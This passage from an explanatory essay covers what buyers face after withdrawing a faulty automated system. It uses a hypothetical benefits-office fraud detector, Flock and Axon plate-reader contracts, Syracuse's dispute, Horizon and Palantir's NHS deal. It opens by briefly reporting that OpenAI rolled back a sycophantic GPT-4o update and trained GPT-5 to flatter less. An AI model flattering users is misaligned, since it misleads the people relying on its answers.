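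OpenAI went further than the rollback with its next model, GPT-5, which it trained specifically to be less sycophantic. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model 0.052 on a test where lower scores are better. The card gives no score for the withdrawn update, so it doesn't show how much the rollback had helped. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it released GPT-5, but brought it back after some paying customers asked for more time and said they preferred its warmth. OpenAI (2026) set the model's final retirement from ChatGPT for 13 February 2026.

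OpenAI could act within days because it had a working earlier version and needed nobody's permission to use it. Arkansas needed federal approval for its earlier method and couldn't get it. The benefits office should therefore check whether its fallback is lawful and whether it works. It should also set an end date for any interim arrangement, since even short contracts can become permanent.

### How long to wait

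Suppose the office has found a possible successor and must choose between starting it now and evaluating it first. The decision depends on five quantities:

- q, the chance that a failure cause is still present
- s, the chance that the evaluation would find the cause if it were there
- H, the harm the cause would do if the office started the successor without noticing it
- c, the weekly cost of the gap
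- t, the number of weeks the evaluation takes

Without an evaluation, the expected harm is q × H. An evaluation would prevent a fraction s of it, at a cost of c for each week of delay. The office should therefore evaluate first if

q × s × H > c × t

Suppose the successor would falsely accuse another 4,000 people over a year before anyone stopped it, and each accusation would do $1,250 of harm in missed rent, fees and distress. H is then $5 million. The gap costs $100,000 a week, and the office estimates q at 0.4 and s at 0.7. The evaluation is therefore worth 0.4 × 0.7 × $5 million, or $1.4 million, enough to cover up to 14 weeks of the gap.

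An interim arrangement gives the office more time. Suppose it investigates only the 1,000 highest-scoring claims each year, without stopping any payments, and finds that 500 are bad. That is half as many as it found before, so c falls to $50,000 and an evaluation of up to 28 weeks is worthwhile. This calculation leaves out any harm the interim arrangement does to the other 500 claimants, which the office should add to c.

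At fourteen weeks, the evaluation is no better than no evaluation, and the best length may be much shorter. With q × H at $2 million and c at $100,000, an extra week is worthwhile only if it raises s, the chance of finding the cause, by at least five percentage points. Checking how the successor handles seasonal workers may easily do that in the first week, but a twelfth week of evaluation may not. A general accuracy test that rarely reveals the cause might have an s of only 0.1, in which case even two weeks would be too long.

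H also depends on how quickly the office would notice a failure. OpenAI recognised its problem within days, while the benefits office found out from a newspaper. If the office could reliably detect and stop a bad successor within a month, H would fall to about $417,000 and the evaluation would justify little more than a week's delay. Better monitoring can therefore be a reason to start earlier, if the office can undo the harm done in that month or is willing to accept it.

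The formula leaves out the further delay if the evaluation reports a problem and the office has to repair the successor or find another. Some of these reports will be false alarms. Suppose the evaluation wrongly reports a cause in 20% of sound successors. The chance of a false alarm is 0.6 × 0.2, or 12%, and the chance of a correct finding is 0.4 × 0.7, or 28%, so the office has a 40% chance of a further delay. If that delay lasts ten weeks, its expected cost is $400,000. This reduces the value of the evaluation to $1 million and the longest worthwhile evaluation to 10 weeks, or 24 with the interim arrangement.

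A constant c is also unrealistic for a service with a queue, where each week of delay costs more than the last. All of these inputs are estimates, and managers who want to start soon can easily persuade themselves that q is 0.1, which would cut the original 14 weeks to three and a half. They should therefore write down their reasons for the figure before they talk to vendors.

The formula's most serious omission is who bears each loss. At the benefits office, taxpayers would bear most of the cost of waiting, while starting too soon would harm falsely accused claimants. The formula treats $1,250 of one tenant's rent money as equal to $1,250 spread across all taxpayers, which few people would accept. In Arkansas, both harms fell on disabled people. New applicants went without care while the state's formula for care hours was banned, and many people already in the programme lost hours while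 it was in use. Putting both harms into dollars would not have settled whose care should come first.

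## How vendors sell after a competitor's failure

While the benefits office works out how long it can wait, salespeople at other companies will have read the same newspaper stories. They know that the office has money for a fraud detector, that suspicious claims are getting through and that its managers have to answer the public's complaints. A rival can also learn from those complaints what to promise. Its product is now much easier to sell, even if it hasn't changed in the past month.

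### Ways into a contract

The simplest pitch is a contrast claim, in which a vendor says it doesn't do what the failed competitor did. Such a claim can be true but useless to the buyer. For example, a rival could honestly tell the benefits office that its software has never stopped anyone's payments. The old vendor's software hadn't either, because the office's own clerks stop payments, under a rule that a new vendor would not change. Contrast claims usually address the reason for withdrawal, because that is what embarrassed the buyer, but the cause of the failure may be different.

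A free trial avoids much of the scrutiny that a price attracts. In March 2026 the city council of Tempe, Arizona, approved a 60-day trial of three licence-plate cameras from Axon, a company best known for Tasers and police body cameras. ABC15's *Tempe tests Axon license plate readers amid Flock backlash* reports that Axon supplied them at no cost. The city wanted to see how the cameras worked and whether they would integrate with existing police systems. A short trial can show that, but it can't show much about misuse because it involves so little use. The trial amounted to 180 camera-days, while the 33 Flock Safety cameras Tempe already had would record for about 12,000 in a year.

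Small purchases also attract less scrutiny. Public bodies usually have to advertise large contracts or get elected members to approve them, while officials can make small purchases themselves. In Denver, the threshold for a council vote is $500,000, and Axon offered the city a one-year contract for plate-reading cameras at $150,000. Even three years at that price would have stayed below the threshold. Axios' *Denver City Council considers Flock's replacement* (2026) explains that the mayor could have signed the one-year contract without a vote but had promised the council a say.

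A company that already supplies the buyer has a further advantage because it can add a product to an existing contract or sell several products as a bundle, and the buyer may never compare the new product with anything else. Elected officials may not notice a new function in equipment that an agency already has. In Syracuse, New York, where leaving Flock later led to a dispute, Central Current asked seven council members whether they knew that police were already scanning plates with Axon products in some patrol cars, and none said yes.

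Buyers have good reasons to use all of these routes. A trial costs less than a mistake, a short contract is easier to leave than a long one, and an existing supplier has already been through some of the buyer's checks. But all of them let a buyer start using a replacement before anyone has worked out what went wrong with the withdrawn system.

### Why cities left Flock

The largest recent test of these sales methods began when US cities turned against Flock. Its cameras photograph the backs of passing cars, and AI reads the licence plates and records details such as make, model and colour. Police use the records to find stolen cars and trace suspects, and can search pictures from other places through a shared national database. Flock told Axios that it has more than 120,000 cameras across the country (*Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras*, 2026).

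According to TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026), cities worried about the cost, data sharing between agencies, the reach of the network and misuse by police officers. Misread plates were not the main complaint. Data sharing, reach and misuse have different causes, and a new supplier would not affect them equally.

Mountain View, California, designed its Flock camera pilot to prohibit out-of-state sharing and access for immigration enforcement. Lee's *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras* reports that a police audit then found that Flock's system had not enforced those limits and that federal agencies had gained access to the data. The city switched off its 30 cameras on 2 February 2026 and ended the contract three weeks later. Because the supplier's product was at fault, changing supplier was a reasonable response.

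Authorized users have also misused the system. Police officers have used the cameras' records to stalk women, according to MPR News' *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening* (2026). In August, Chandler, Arizona, decided to stop using 40 Flock cameras after a routine audit found a use of the system that ordinary police work couldn't explain, according to the City of Chandler's *Chandler Discontinues Use of Flock's Automated License Plate Readers* (2026). Officers could misuse another company's database in the same way.

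Some critics say license plate cameras do harm even when everyone follows the rules, because they record the movements of people who aren't suspected of anything. In *Flock Safety alternatives* (Diaz, 2026), Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital privacy group, compared the cameras to a GPS device on a car, because someone who passes 12 of them on the way to work has revealed the whole route. Any company's plate readers would do this if they were in the same places and kept the same records.

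The number of cities leaving Flock rose quickly during 2026. Between the start of 2025 and February 2026, at least 30 localities switched off their Flock cameras or cancelled contracts, according to Michigan Public (2026). By mid-July, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had counted more than 55 that had ended contracts within a year, according to *LAPD Drops Flock Safety Contract as Backlash Against AI Surveillance Grows Nationwide* (Curl, 2026). On 22 August, MPR News put the number at about 100, using a database run by the campaign DeFlock. On 30 August, TechSpot reported a count by Secure Justice, an anti-surveillance group, of 214 since 2021, including 165 in 2026, 90 of them in August.

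These figures don't form a single series. Ninety cancellations in August is about three a day, which would add only about 24 in eight days, so most of the jump from 100 to 214 must come from different ways of counting. DeFlock's figure includes cities that turned down a deal, while Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* includes suspensions and uses the date of the vote or announcement, which may come before the cameras are shut off. Opponents of the cameras compiled most of these counts, but all of them indicate a large increase, which continued into the autumn. In November San Diego's council voted unanimously to shut off the city's cameras, according to DeFlock The USA's *San Diego Ends Flock Contract* (2026).

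Flock says its business is still growing. A spokesperson told reporters that new city partnerships had outnumbered non-renewals by about ten to one in 2026, and its chief executive, Garrett Langley, said Flock would add seven times as many customers as it lost. Flock did not say how many it had added. If, as it says, more than 5,000 communities use its products, the 165 departures come to roughly 3%.

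### What the competitors promised

Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, told investors that "a significant number of agencies" wanted to switch to Axon's plate readers, and credited the company's "controls and privacy work", a polite contrast with Flock. Axon would not tell MPR News how much business it had gained from cancelled Flock contracts. 404 Media's *Cities Are Ditching Flock, Immediately Replacing It With Axon License Plate Readers* found only "a handful" of cities that had switched at once, so immediate switches did happen but may not have been typical.

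Smith also promised AI tools that would watch for unusual searches and catch officers who abused their access. This promise addresses misuse by insiders, which most of the other promises do not. But Smith said that Axon "will be building" these tools, so agencies that switched in August could not yet rely on them. *Arizona police cancel Flock contracts over data misuse* (2026) reports that Axon did not respond when FOX 10 Phoenix asked how the tools would work.

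Axon had little history with this product, having introduced its fixed plate reader, Outpost, in April 2025, according to Police1's *Axon rolls out new ALPR cameras, Ring integration to boost real-time policing* (2025). A new product with few customers can have a clean record by luck. Suppose 2% of cities that use plate readers discover a serious abuse each year, whichever company supplies them. A vendor with ten customers would then have an 82% chance of getting through its first year without one, and could truthfully advertise its clean record.

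Flock used contrast claims too. Langley said it made no sense for Denver to choose Axon, which he said "works with ICE", the federal immigration enforcement agency, and lacked Flock's guardrails and transparency. Axon does have contracts worth millions of dollars with the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE, for products such as body cameras and Tasers, but selling Tasers to the department doesn't give it access to a city's plate records. The contracts are a fair reason to ask whether Axon would resist pressure from an important customer, but Mountain View's audit is much stronger evidence of a failure to keep federal agencies out.

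Guariglia objected that cities were "replacing one color of camera for another", with the same dangers. The security expert Bruce Schneier also doubted that switching made a difference, in *Axon Is Another License Plate Surveillance Company* (2026). They are right that a new vendor's cameras still record ordinary drivers, and largely right that officers can still misuse them. But their claim goes too far on outside access, because companies can design their networks differently, and Denver tried to benefit from such a difference in its contract with Axon.

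### Denver's contract with Axon

Denver had 111 license plate cameras from Flock. ICE, or police acting on its behalf, searched the city's data more than 1,400 times between June 2024 and April 2025, according to the ACLU of Colorado (2026), citing Flock's audit logs. The council rejected a contract extension in May 2025, but Mayor Mike Johnston twice extended the contract without the council. The city's auditor refused to countersign it because of "a risk of liability for the city", according to Colorado Politics' *Denver ends contract with license plate camera vendor Flock*. Flock maintained that it did not work with immigration authorities and that its customers controlled their data.

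In February 2026 Johnston announced that Axon would take over. The city had asked for proposals only a week earlier according to the ACLU, or "nearly two weeks" earlier according to CBS News' *Denver selects new provider for license plate reader services*. Either way, there was little time for other companies to make offers or for the city to examine them.

Axon was already a major supplier to Denver. Two months earlier, the council had approved a five-year, $27 million contract with the company for 2,563 body cameras and 2,175 Tasers. The plate-reader contract costs less than 3% of what the city pays under that deal in an average year. Denver already kept its body-camera footage on Axon's storage platform, and the plate records were to go there too. This long relationship gave the city useful evidence about how reliably Axon stores video. That evidence is less useful for plate records, which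 raise the different problem of who can search them and for what purpose.

Council members received the contract on 13 March, five days before a committee voted on it. Denver's Surveillance Task Force, set up to advise the city on such purchases, received it on 19 March, the day after the committee vote. In a letter, task force members and community organizations asked the council to vote no, arguing that the city was rushing into another contract before it had any rules for the technology. They pointed out that Axon's own ethics board had called in 2019 for open public debate before any agency acquired plate readers, and that nine of the board's twelve members resigned in 2022 after Axon ignored their concerns about real-time surveillance. Those concerns are relevant to Denver because its new cameras can stream live video.

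According to The Denver Gazette's *Denver Council narrowly approves deal with Axon* (2026), the council approved the Axon contract by seven votes to six on the evening of 31 March, the day the Flock contract was due to end. Flock's cameras came down the same day. Councilwoman Sarah Parady argued that Denver had let Flock expand without oversight and should not repeat the mistake. Councilman Kevin Flynn replied that the contract had stronger safeguards than an ordinance would have. Flynn may have been right about the details, since a contract can specify things that a general law leaves open. But this contract lasts one year and binds one company, while an ordinance could bind the police and whichever company came next.

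There was a real case against going without the cameras. City officials said Flock's cameras had helped police recover 446 stolen vehicles and make 528 arrests since the summer of 2024, according to Denver7. Nobody knows how many of those cars and suspects police would have found anyway, but probably not all of them. The ACLU still thought pausing the programme was less risky than continuing it without rules.

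Denver did get better terms, but anyone choosing a replacement needs to know which of those terms remove a cause of the old failure, and whether the city had to change supplier to get them.

| Term in the Axon deal | Problem it addresses | Did it require a new supplier? |
|---|---|---|
| No national search network | Access by outside agencies | Partly: Flock's customers can opt out of its network, but Axon has none |
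| No access for federal agencies | Access by outside agencies | No: Denver had already added this to a Flock extension |
| Case number and reason for every search | Misuse by police | No: the police could adopt this rule themselves |
| 50 cameras in place of 111 | Recording of ordinary drivers | No |
| Records kept for 21 days, not 30 | Recording of ordinary drivers | Probably not: Flock later shortened its own period |
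| City owns the data, with no sale or AI training | Use of the data by the vendor | Unclear: Flock already said that customers controlled their data |

Axon's lack of a national network is the best argument for the switch, because outside agencies cannot search through a network that doesn't exist. A setting that restricts sharing can be wrong, as Mountain View discovered. If Axon builds a network later, Denver's contract opts the city out of data sharing, but the city would then be relying on a setting again. Denver did not need Axon to get a ban on federal access, since Denver7 links to a report that the city had already written one into a five-month extension with Flock.

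Denver is going from 111 cameras that keep records for 30 days to 50 that keep them for 21. At full retention, that cuts stored traffic from 3,330 camera-days to 1,050. If every camera sees about the same number of cars, the city will store 68% fewer records. The real reduction is probably smaller, because the city has good reason to keep cameras on the busiest roads. Most of the reduction comes from having fewer cameras, which Denver could have achieved by taking down 61 of Flock's.

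Under the substitution test, changing vendors does not solve misuse by officers, who could abuse another company's records just as easily. Requiring a case number makes abuse harder to hide, but only if someone checks that the case exists and relates to the car. The deal also provides for audits and regular data reviews, but their value depends on who carries them out and whether anyone outside the police sees the results.

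### Cities that did something else

Tempe began as Denver did. In early August 2026, months after its Axon trial was approved, the city stopped automatically sharing Flock data and opened a website showing how police used the cameras. On 26 August it switched off all 33 Flock cameras and announced that it would not seek another company to replace them. According to FOX 10 Phoenix's *'The risk of misuse is too great'*, city officials said that nobody had misused the cameras in Tempe, but cases elsewhere in Arizona had persuaded them that the risk was too high.

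Councilmember Bobby Nichols explained why a rival company's system would not be acceptable either. When reporters asked whether any privacy safeguards would help, Nichols objected to the business model itself, which Nichols believed required constant infringement of the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches. Flock cites court rulings that its system does not violate the amendment. But if Nichols is right about the cause, switching to another plate-reader company would not remove it, and Tempe's decision follows logically.

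When Tempe gave up its Flock cameras, it lost one of the tools used by a control centre that its police credited with more than 1,200 assists to investigations since the summer of 2024, according to ABC15's *Multiple Valley communities end license plate reader program*. The city says only that it is not looking for an alternative "at this time", and Flock cameras remain on Arizona State University's campus in Tempe because the university owns its system separately, as The State Press' *Flock cameras to remain on ASU campus* (2026) reports.

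Boulder, Colorado, took longer over its choice than Denver did. It announced an open competition, a data governance task force and a temporary extension with Flock on renegotiated terms, according to the City of Boulder. The extension let the city compare bids without losing its cameras or accepting the old terms. The city planned to score proposals out of 100 for factors including technology, cost and privacy compliance, according to Axios' *Boulder opens bids for license plate readers* (2026). Under a points system, a low price and impressive features can make up for a poor privacy score. A buyer who has just withdrawn a system should therefore exclude any product with the same known cause of failure before scoring bids.

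Fitchburg, Wisconsin, decided not to renew with Flock and gave its police 120 days to find a provider that offered more control over access to data. The city identified the problem it wanted to fix, which many buyers don't do, but it assumed that it needed another provider.

### What competition can fix

Treating every rival as an opportunist would be unfair. A vendor would have little reason to correct a fault if customers could never leave, and a competitor's salesperson may be the first to tell a buyer that better terms exist. In August, as cancellations mounted, Flock responded to the criticism by announcing a shorter retention period and stronger safeguards for local searches. The ACLU found the changes largely unsatisfying, but they also apply to customers who never threatened to leave.

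Threatening to leave can also get a customer better terms. Flock ran 138 cameras in Los Angeles when the city's police said in July that they would not renew their contract because of concerns about data ownership. Less than a week later they were renegotiating it to include stronger privacy protections, according to Fortune (2026). Dunwoody, Georgia, twice delayed its renewal and signed only after Flock agreed to more safeguards.

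Competition best corrects faults that buyers can see and care about. Federal access to plate records became a national story, so vendors now compete to rule it out. An officer's improper search is much harder to see, and a driver whose movements are recorded may never learn of the search. Police departments are the customers, and they may prefer a more powerful product. Axon's ethics board warned in 2019 that without regulation, competition could encourage "a race-to-the-bottom of more pervasive and more powerful surveillance". Denver's purchase reduced the number of cameras and shortened storage, but it also added live video streaming.

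### Questions for the salesperson

A buyer can test a pitch with three questions:

1. Which failure cause does the pitch name?
2. What evidence shows that this cause is absent from the new product, in the place where the buyer will use it?
3. Who produced that evidence?

Axon's pitch to Denver does fairly well on the first question, because Axon named outside access, a documented cause of the trouble with Flock. On the second, the lack of a national network is good evidence about one route into the data. The promise that no federal agency would see the records is weaker, since Mountain View had similar limits on paper. A better test would be to try a search from an unauthorised account and check whether the system blocked it and logged the attempt. On the third question, most of the assurances came from Axon and from the mayor's office, which wanted the deal. The ACLU and other opponents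 also had an interest in the outcome, but the searches they cited were in Flock's audit logs, which other people could examine. Denver should insist on the same access to Axon's logs for an auditor chosen by neither Axon nor the police.

A rival vendor might make the benefits office a more technical pitch, reporting that its model wrongly flags only 2% of honest claimants in a neighbouring county. The old model wrongly flagged 4,000 of the office's 98,000 honest claimants, or about 4%, so the new one appears to halve the problem. The vendor is attributing the false accusations to an inaccurate model. But even a perfect model would have to wrongly flag at least 3,000 honest claimants a year, or 3.1%, to meet the office's quota, so no product can reach 2% there until the quota is lowered.

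The county's result may be genuine. Perhaps the county flags fewer claims or has monthly income records, so its seasonal workers never had the problem that the office's records create. The vendor also chose which county to present. Before discussing a price, the office should ask for the saved claims of seasonal workers to be scored with the vendor's model, using the office's averaged incomes and usual cut-off. Someone not paid by the vendor should run the model and count the false accusations.

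## Lock-in to the old supplier, the new one and the kind of system

Even if a rival's model does well on the saved claims of seasonal workers, the benefits office may stay with its old vendor because moving would cost too much. Lock-in occurs when the cost of changing supplier keeps a buyer with one it would otherwise leave. This switching cost is the one-off cost of moving to another system, in money, time, data and retraining.

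After a withdrawal, lock-in can take three forms. The office may be unable to leave the vendor whose model failed. It may change vendors but tie itself to the new one by signing a long contract in a hurry. Or it may be free to change vendors but keep buying fraud-scoring models, because it hired its staff and set its budget on the assumption that it would have such a model.

### What makes moving expensive

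The old vendor holds years of claims, scores and outcomes, often in its own format. A customer may own that data under its contract and still not get a usable copy. Stanley, an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, relays a report that Flock appears to give customers low-resolution copies of their footage without time stamps. A city could not properly test a replacement with those copies.

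Connections to other software add to the cost of switching. The office's model reads the income records and sends flags to the payment system, so a new vendor has to rebuild and test both links. The more functions one supplier provides, the more links there are. In Berkeley, California, police already used Flock's plate readers and proposed adding fixed cameras, private video feeds and drones on the same platform. *Police Accountability Board Recommendations to Council* (2026) accepted that the expansion would probably make police work easier, but warned that retraining, new hardware, policy rewrites and data migration could then make leaving Flock impractical.

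Staff also learn how a particular system behaves. A clerk who knows that the old model's scores above 80 usually mean trouble has to learn what 80 means in the new one. If the office used a language model to draft letters, its staff would have adjusted their prompts, the written instructions they give the model, until the results were acceptable. Another model might respond differently to the same prompts. Rewriting and testing 60 prompts, at a day each, would take one person 12 weeks.

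The contract itself can be the largest obstacle, since a buyer that leaves early may have to pay for the years it doesn't use.

### When a move pays for itself

Suppose moving costs the benefits office $2 million: $700,000 to rebuild the connections, $500,000 to convert the data, $300,000 to retrain staff and $500,000 in overlapping fees. The new vendor charges $200,000 a year less than the old one. If the move removes the cause of the failure, the office also expects 400 fewer false accusations a year, worth $500,000 at the earlier figure of $1,250 each. There is a 40% chance that the cause remains and the move prevents none of that harm, so the expected benefit from avoided harm is 0.6 × $500,000, or $300,000 a year.

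| What the office counts | Yearly benefit | Time to recover $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Lower fees | $200,000 | 10 years |
| Lower fees and all the avoided harm | $700,000 | About 2.9 years |
| Lower fees and avoided harm, with a 40% chance that the cause remains | $500,000 | 4 years |

If the office plans five years ahead, it is locked in according to the first row but not the other two. A finance manager who counts only the fees will reject the move, because the harm to claimants appears in nobody's budget.

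Four years is also a misleading average. The office will recover its money in 2.9 years if the cause is gone and in 10 if it isn't, and within those 10 years it will probably have replaced the system again. It is worth spending a little to find out which case applies before spending $2 million.

The office should count prevented harm as a benefit of moving only if it couldn't prevent that harm by staying. If it could avoid the same 400 accusations by correcting its income records and lowering the number of flags, the only benefit of moving would be the lower fees, and the payback period would return to 10 years.

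### Syracuse and its old cameras

Syracuse, New York, signed a contract with Flock in October 2023. It was worth $250,000 for 26 plate readers, according to NCC News, though the city only ever had 13 in place. Police later discovered that they had mistakenly opted into Flock's national network, which let officers elsewhere search the city's data. Central Current reported that those officers searched it about 4.4 million times between June 2024 and July 2025, and that 2,097 of the searches related to immigration.

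As the city prepared to switch from Flock to Axon, Flock's chief legal officer, Dan Haley, wrote to the mayor on 23 January 2026. According to Central Current, Haley said the city could end its Flock contract early only for a material breach (a serious failure by Flock to do what it had promised), and only after giving Flock 30 days to fix it. Haley knew of no such breach. Without one, the contract would run until October 2027, and taxpayers could end up paying both companies. Councillors still voted 7–1 on 9 February for a five-year Axon contract worth about $423,000.

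In March the council used a power that didn't depend on the contract, revoking Flock's permission to operate on city streets and ordering the company to remove its equipment by 26 May. This did not end the contract, and Flock left the readers up. Police kept using them until 19 June, and unplugged them only after Central Current had begun asking whether they were still active. Flock eventually took them down, about eight months after councillors had first considered blocking the company. Flock had told NCC News that it would enforce the contract, while the city wouldn't discuss its legal strategy. The police's use of cameras their own city had banned is more striking than the money at stake, which was modest for a city because the whole contract was worth $250,000.

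Other places have had trouble even switching Flock's cameras off. Dayton, Ohio, and Evanston, Illinois, had workers cover them with rubbish bags because officials weren't sure whether the cameras were still recording. 404 Media found that cities also doubted whether they had the legal right to take the cameras down themselves. One critic told Fortune (2026) that cities had signed without noticing that they "lacked legal or technical mechanisms" to make Flock shut its cameras down. Abington Township, Pennsylvania, is trying the route that Haley described. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the township alleges data leaks breached its contract, and that it approved Axon cameras in August while still trying to get out of it.

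Flock's contract with Syracuse gives the company a perpetual right to use "anonymized" data, including for training algorithms, even after the city leaves, Central Current reported. In 2023, a group of experts and officials set up by the mayor advised that the vendor should not use the data to improve its products at all. City officials say they followed this advice, since Flock removes identifying details such as plate numbers, times and locations. Johannes Himmelreich, a member of the group, doubts that this is enough, because a photograph of a car also shows the street around it.

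Haley calls such clauses "ubiquitous" and gives a harmless example of engineers using old images to teach the system a state's new plate design. The clause allows much more than that, though the example may be typical of what Flock does. If a buyer left because of how its vendor used data, switching would not fix the problem for data the vendor had already collected.

### Horizon, and a business that could not stop

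The UK Post Office has depended on a faulty system for far longer. Its branches record sales and cash in Horizon, which is ordinary accounting software from Fujitsu, not AI. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted hundreds of subpostmasters, the people who run branches, in cases that relied on Horizon's figures. Branches were still using the software more than five years after the High Court in London found, in *Bates v Post Office* (2019), that its bugs had caused it to show shortfalls that did not exist.

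The Post Office could hardly switch its system off, as the benefits office did, because more than 11,000 branches needed it to serve customers. It had to build or buy a replacement first. Its main attempt, New Branch IT, ran far over budget and late, and each delay meant paying Fujitsu for longer.

But the worst of the harm could end while the software stayed. People went to prison because the Post Office treated Horizon's false figures as proof, and its prosecutions had largely stopped by 2015, when it was still using Horizon. A buyer that can't leave for years should change the procedure around the system at once. For example, the benefits office could end its practice of stopping payments on the day of a flag.

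### Tied to the successor

A buyer that rushes to replace a withdrawn system can become locked in to the new supplier as soon as it leaves the old one. Berkeley's oversight board pointed out that the city's "leverage is highest before signing". An organisation that has just switched off a system has less of that leverage, because the vendor knows the buyer can't wait.

A long contract can be reasonable, because the vendor may need several years to recover the cost of installation and may offer a lower price in return. Suppose a successor costs the benefits office $1 million a year on one-year contracts, with a discount for committing to five years. If there is a 40% chance that the cause of the old system's failure remains, and the office would discover this and leave after a year, the one-year contracts have an expected cost of 0.6 × $5 million + 0.4 × $1 million, or $3.4 million. The five-year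 contract would cost $5 million at full price even if the office stopped using the system, so the discount would have to exceed 32% to be worth taking. A smaller discount would be enough if the vendor was likely to raise its price at each renewal. A break clause after the first year would give the office most of the protection of one-year contracts.

One purchase can also become the justification for the next. The UK's Ministry of Defence awarded Palantir, an American data company, a data analytics agreement without a competition. Ministers cited a lack of viable alternatives and the need to stay compatible with existing systems, UK Defence Journal reports. Both can be valid legal grounds, and compatibility saves money. But without a competition, rivals may never get to show that they could do the job.

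### Buying the same kind of system again

Being able to change vendors easily does not help if the problem is the type of system. Suppose the benefits office employs 25 investigators who each handle 200 cases a year. Together they need 5,000 flagged cases a year, and that many flags guarantees at least 3,000 false accusations. If the office cut the flags to 1,000, 20 investigators would have nothing to do. Managers choosing a successor will therefore probably ask vendors for 5,000 flags without deciding that this is the right number. To avoid this, they would have to give the investigators other work, such as helping claimants correct their records before an overpayment occurs.

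In Syracuse, police began working in November 2025 to install Axon's readers, to "minimize any lapse in coverage," as their chief put it, so the city never found out how it would manage without any. The city had 13 working Flock readers before its quarrel with the company. Police later had 19 readers on the streets and asked for seven more, which would bring the total to 26, twice the number before the quarrel. The council voted 6–3 for more readers days after pledging to delay the decision. Police may find the cameras useful, which would be a good reason to keep some, but nothing in the public dispute explains the total better than the city's earlier order for 26.

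Lock-in can begin before a buyer has paid anything. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025) explains that by the time the bill for a free trial arrives, the decision to pay looks like the "continuation of service". Buyers can avoid this by letting the trial end, as Austin, Texas, did with its Flock pilot in July 2025.

### Palantir and the NHS

The largest current argument about lock-in is over the NHS Federated Data Platform, which has not been withdrawn. The platform connects data that hospitals and other health bodies in England keep in different places, and helps them with tasks such as scheduling operations. It includes AI tools, according to a ministerial answer published by UK Parliament (2026). Palantir leads the group of companies that supplies it, under a deal worth up to £330 million over seven years. *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* (Powell, 2026)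 lists critics' concerns, including lock-in, Palantir's values, public trust and thin evidence of benefits.

The contract began in March 2024 with a three-year term and options to extend it by two years, then one year, then another year. In June 2026, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* described the government as "worryingly comfortable" with its dependence on a few technology companies. The committee of MPs wanted ministers to let the contract end at the first opportunity and to publish a fully costed exit plan, Pulse reported.

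Ministers chose the two-year extension instead. On 16 November, health minister James Frith told MPs that the contract would end in 2029 and that the search for a new supplier would formally begin in the second half of 2027 (Stan, 2026, *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*). Frith called the extension "a bridge, not the destination", but did not say whether Palantir could bid again.

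A government review concluded that replacing Palantir within four months would be too disruptive, according to a Financial Times report cited in Novara Media's *UK Government to Extend Palantir’s NHS Contract by Two Years* (2026). That is plausible, but ministers may not have needed a replacement so quickly. In *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir’s NHS contract*, Hegarty (2026), writing for Foxglove, which campaigns against Palantir's role, points out that the contract obliges the company to keep supporting the service for up to 24 months after termination. Counting from March 2027, that support could have lasted until March 2029, when the extended contract is due to end, so ministers could have kept the service running without the extension. Extending the contract may be simpler and safer to manage, but it also gives hospitals two more years to build their work around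 Palantir's software, with no replacement under contract.

The new timetable is tight as well. Ministers expect the purchase to take 18 months. If it starts on 1 July 2027, the earliest possible date, it will finish at the start of January 2029, about three months before the contract ends in March, the month given in Good Law Project's *WIN* (2026). The review considered even four months too short for a switch. If the purchase starts in December 2027, it will finish after the contract ends. The NHS will probably need Palantir for longer, unless the 18 months include the handover or much of the work is done during preparations starting in January 2027.

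medconfidential, in *The debate around last week's Palantir Debate in Westminster Hall*, argues that the NHS could replace Palantir's underlying platform with a competitor's, but that important applications built on it, such as Cancer360, belong to Palantir. Ministers say the contract gives the NHS rights in products the NHS has built itself. A hospital would therefore have to check its rights to each application separately, since a right to export patient data doesn't include a right to the software that makes the data useful.

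In July 2025 a minister told Parliament that the contract had "comprehensive audit and exit" provisions designed to reduce lock-in (Parallel Parliament, *NHS*, 2025). The provisions may be good, and they gave the NHS a right to leave, but it also needed another supplier or an in-house team well before the break date.

### Rules on leaving

In April 2025, the White House budget office told US federal agencies, in memorandum M-25-22, to protect themselves against lock-in when they buy AI, with contract terms on knowledge transfer, the portability of data and models, licensing and transparent pricing. The memorandum has applied to new purchases and extensions of older contracts since the autumn of 2025. It doesn't cover cities or states, so it would not have helped Syracuse.

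The General Services Administration, which runs purchasing contracts for the whole federal government, also wants a standard clause for AI. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports that a revised version was still a proposed rule in August 2026, after more than 75 comments. Palantir asked the agency to withdraw it. Nvidia objected that the clause would place duties on publishers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, even if those publishers had no dealings with the government. If the clause excluded these models, it could make lock-in worse, because a buyer that runs its own copy of a model can keep it when a supplier leaves. The objecting companies have a commercial interest in fewer duties, but they are probably right on this point.

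Since September 2025 the EU's Data Act has required providers of cloud services, which can include vendor-hosted AI software, to let customers switch. Customers need to give at most two months' notice, and the provider must normally complete the transition within 30 days, or within seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. From 12 January 2027 providers may no longer charge for the switch itself.

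The Act gives an office with a fraud detector only limited protection. It allows penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early, as long as the provider explains them before the customer signs. It exempts services built mainly for one customer from some rules, including the ban on switching charges, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed more exemptions for customised services under older contracts. A customer that switches gets its own data back, but not the vendor's model. A European version of the benefits office could move its claims data to a new supplier and still have to pay for the remaining years of its old contract.

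For most buyers, the contract will therefore matter more than the law. Flock's proposed agreement with Berkeley, like the one in Syracuse, let the city leave only for an uncorrected material breach, or if Flock became insolvent. Flock could leave if a scandal in the city threatened its reputation. The board proposed nine changes, including these four:

- the city may leave on reasonable notice without proving a breach
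- Flock deletes all the city's data at the end, including anonymised data, and certifies this in writing
- Flock needs written consent before changing features that affect access to data
- Flock needs consent before transferring the contract to another company

The benefits office would want all four, plus a requirement that the vendor hand over a complete, readable copy of the records before deleting anything. Otherwise the office will lose the evidence it needs to test the successor. The office should ask for a trial export during the first year, while the vendor still hopes for a renewal.

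### The case for staying

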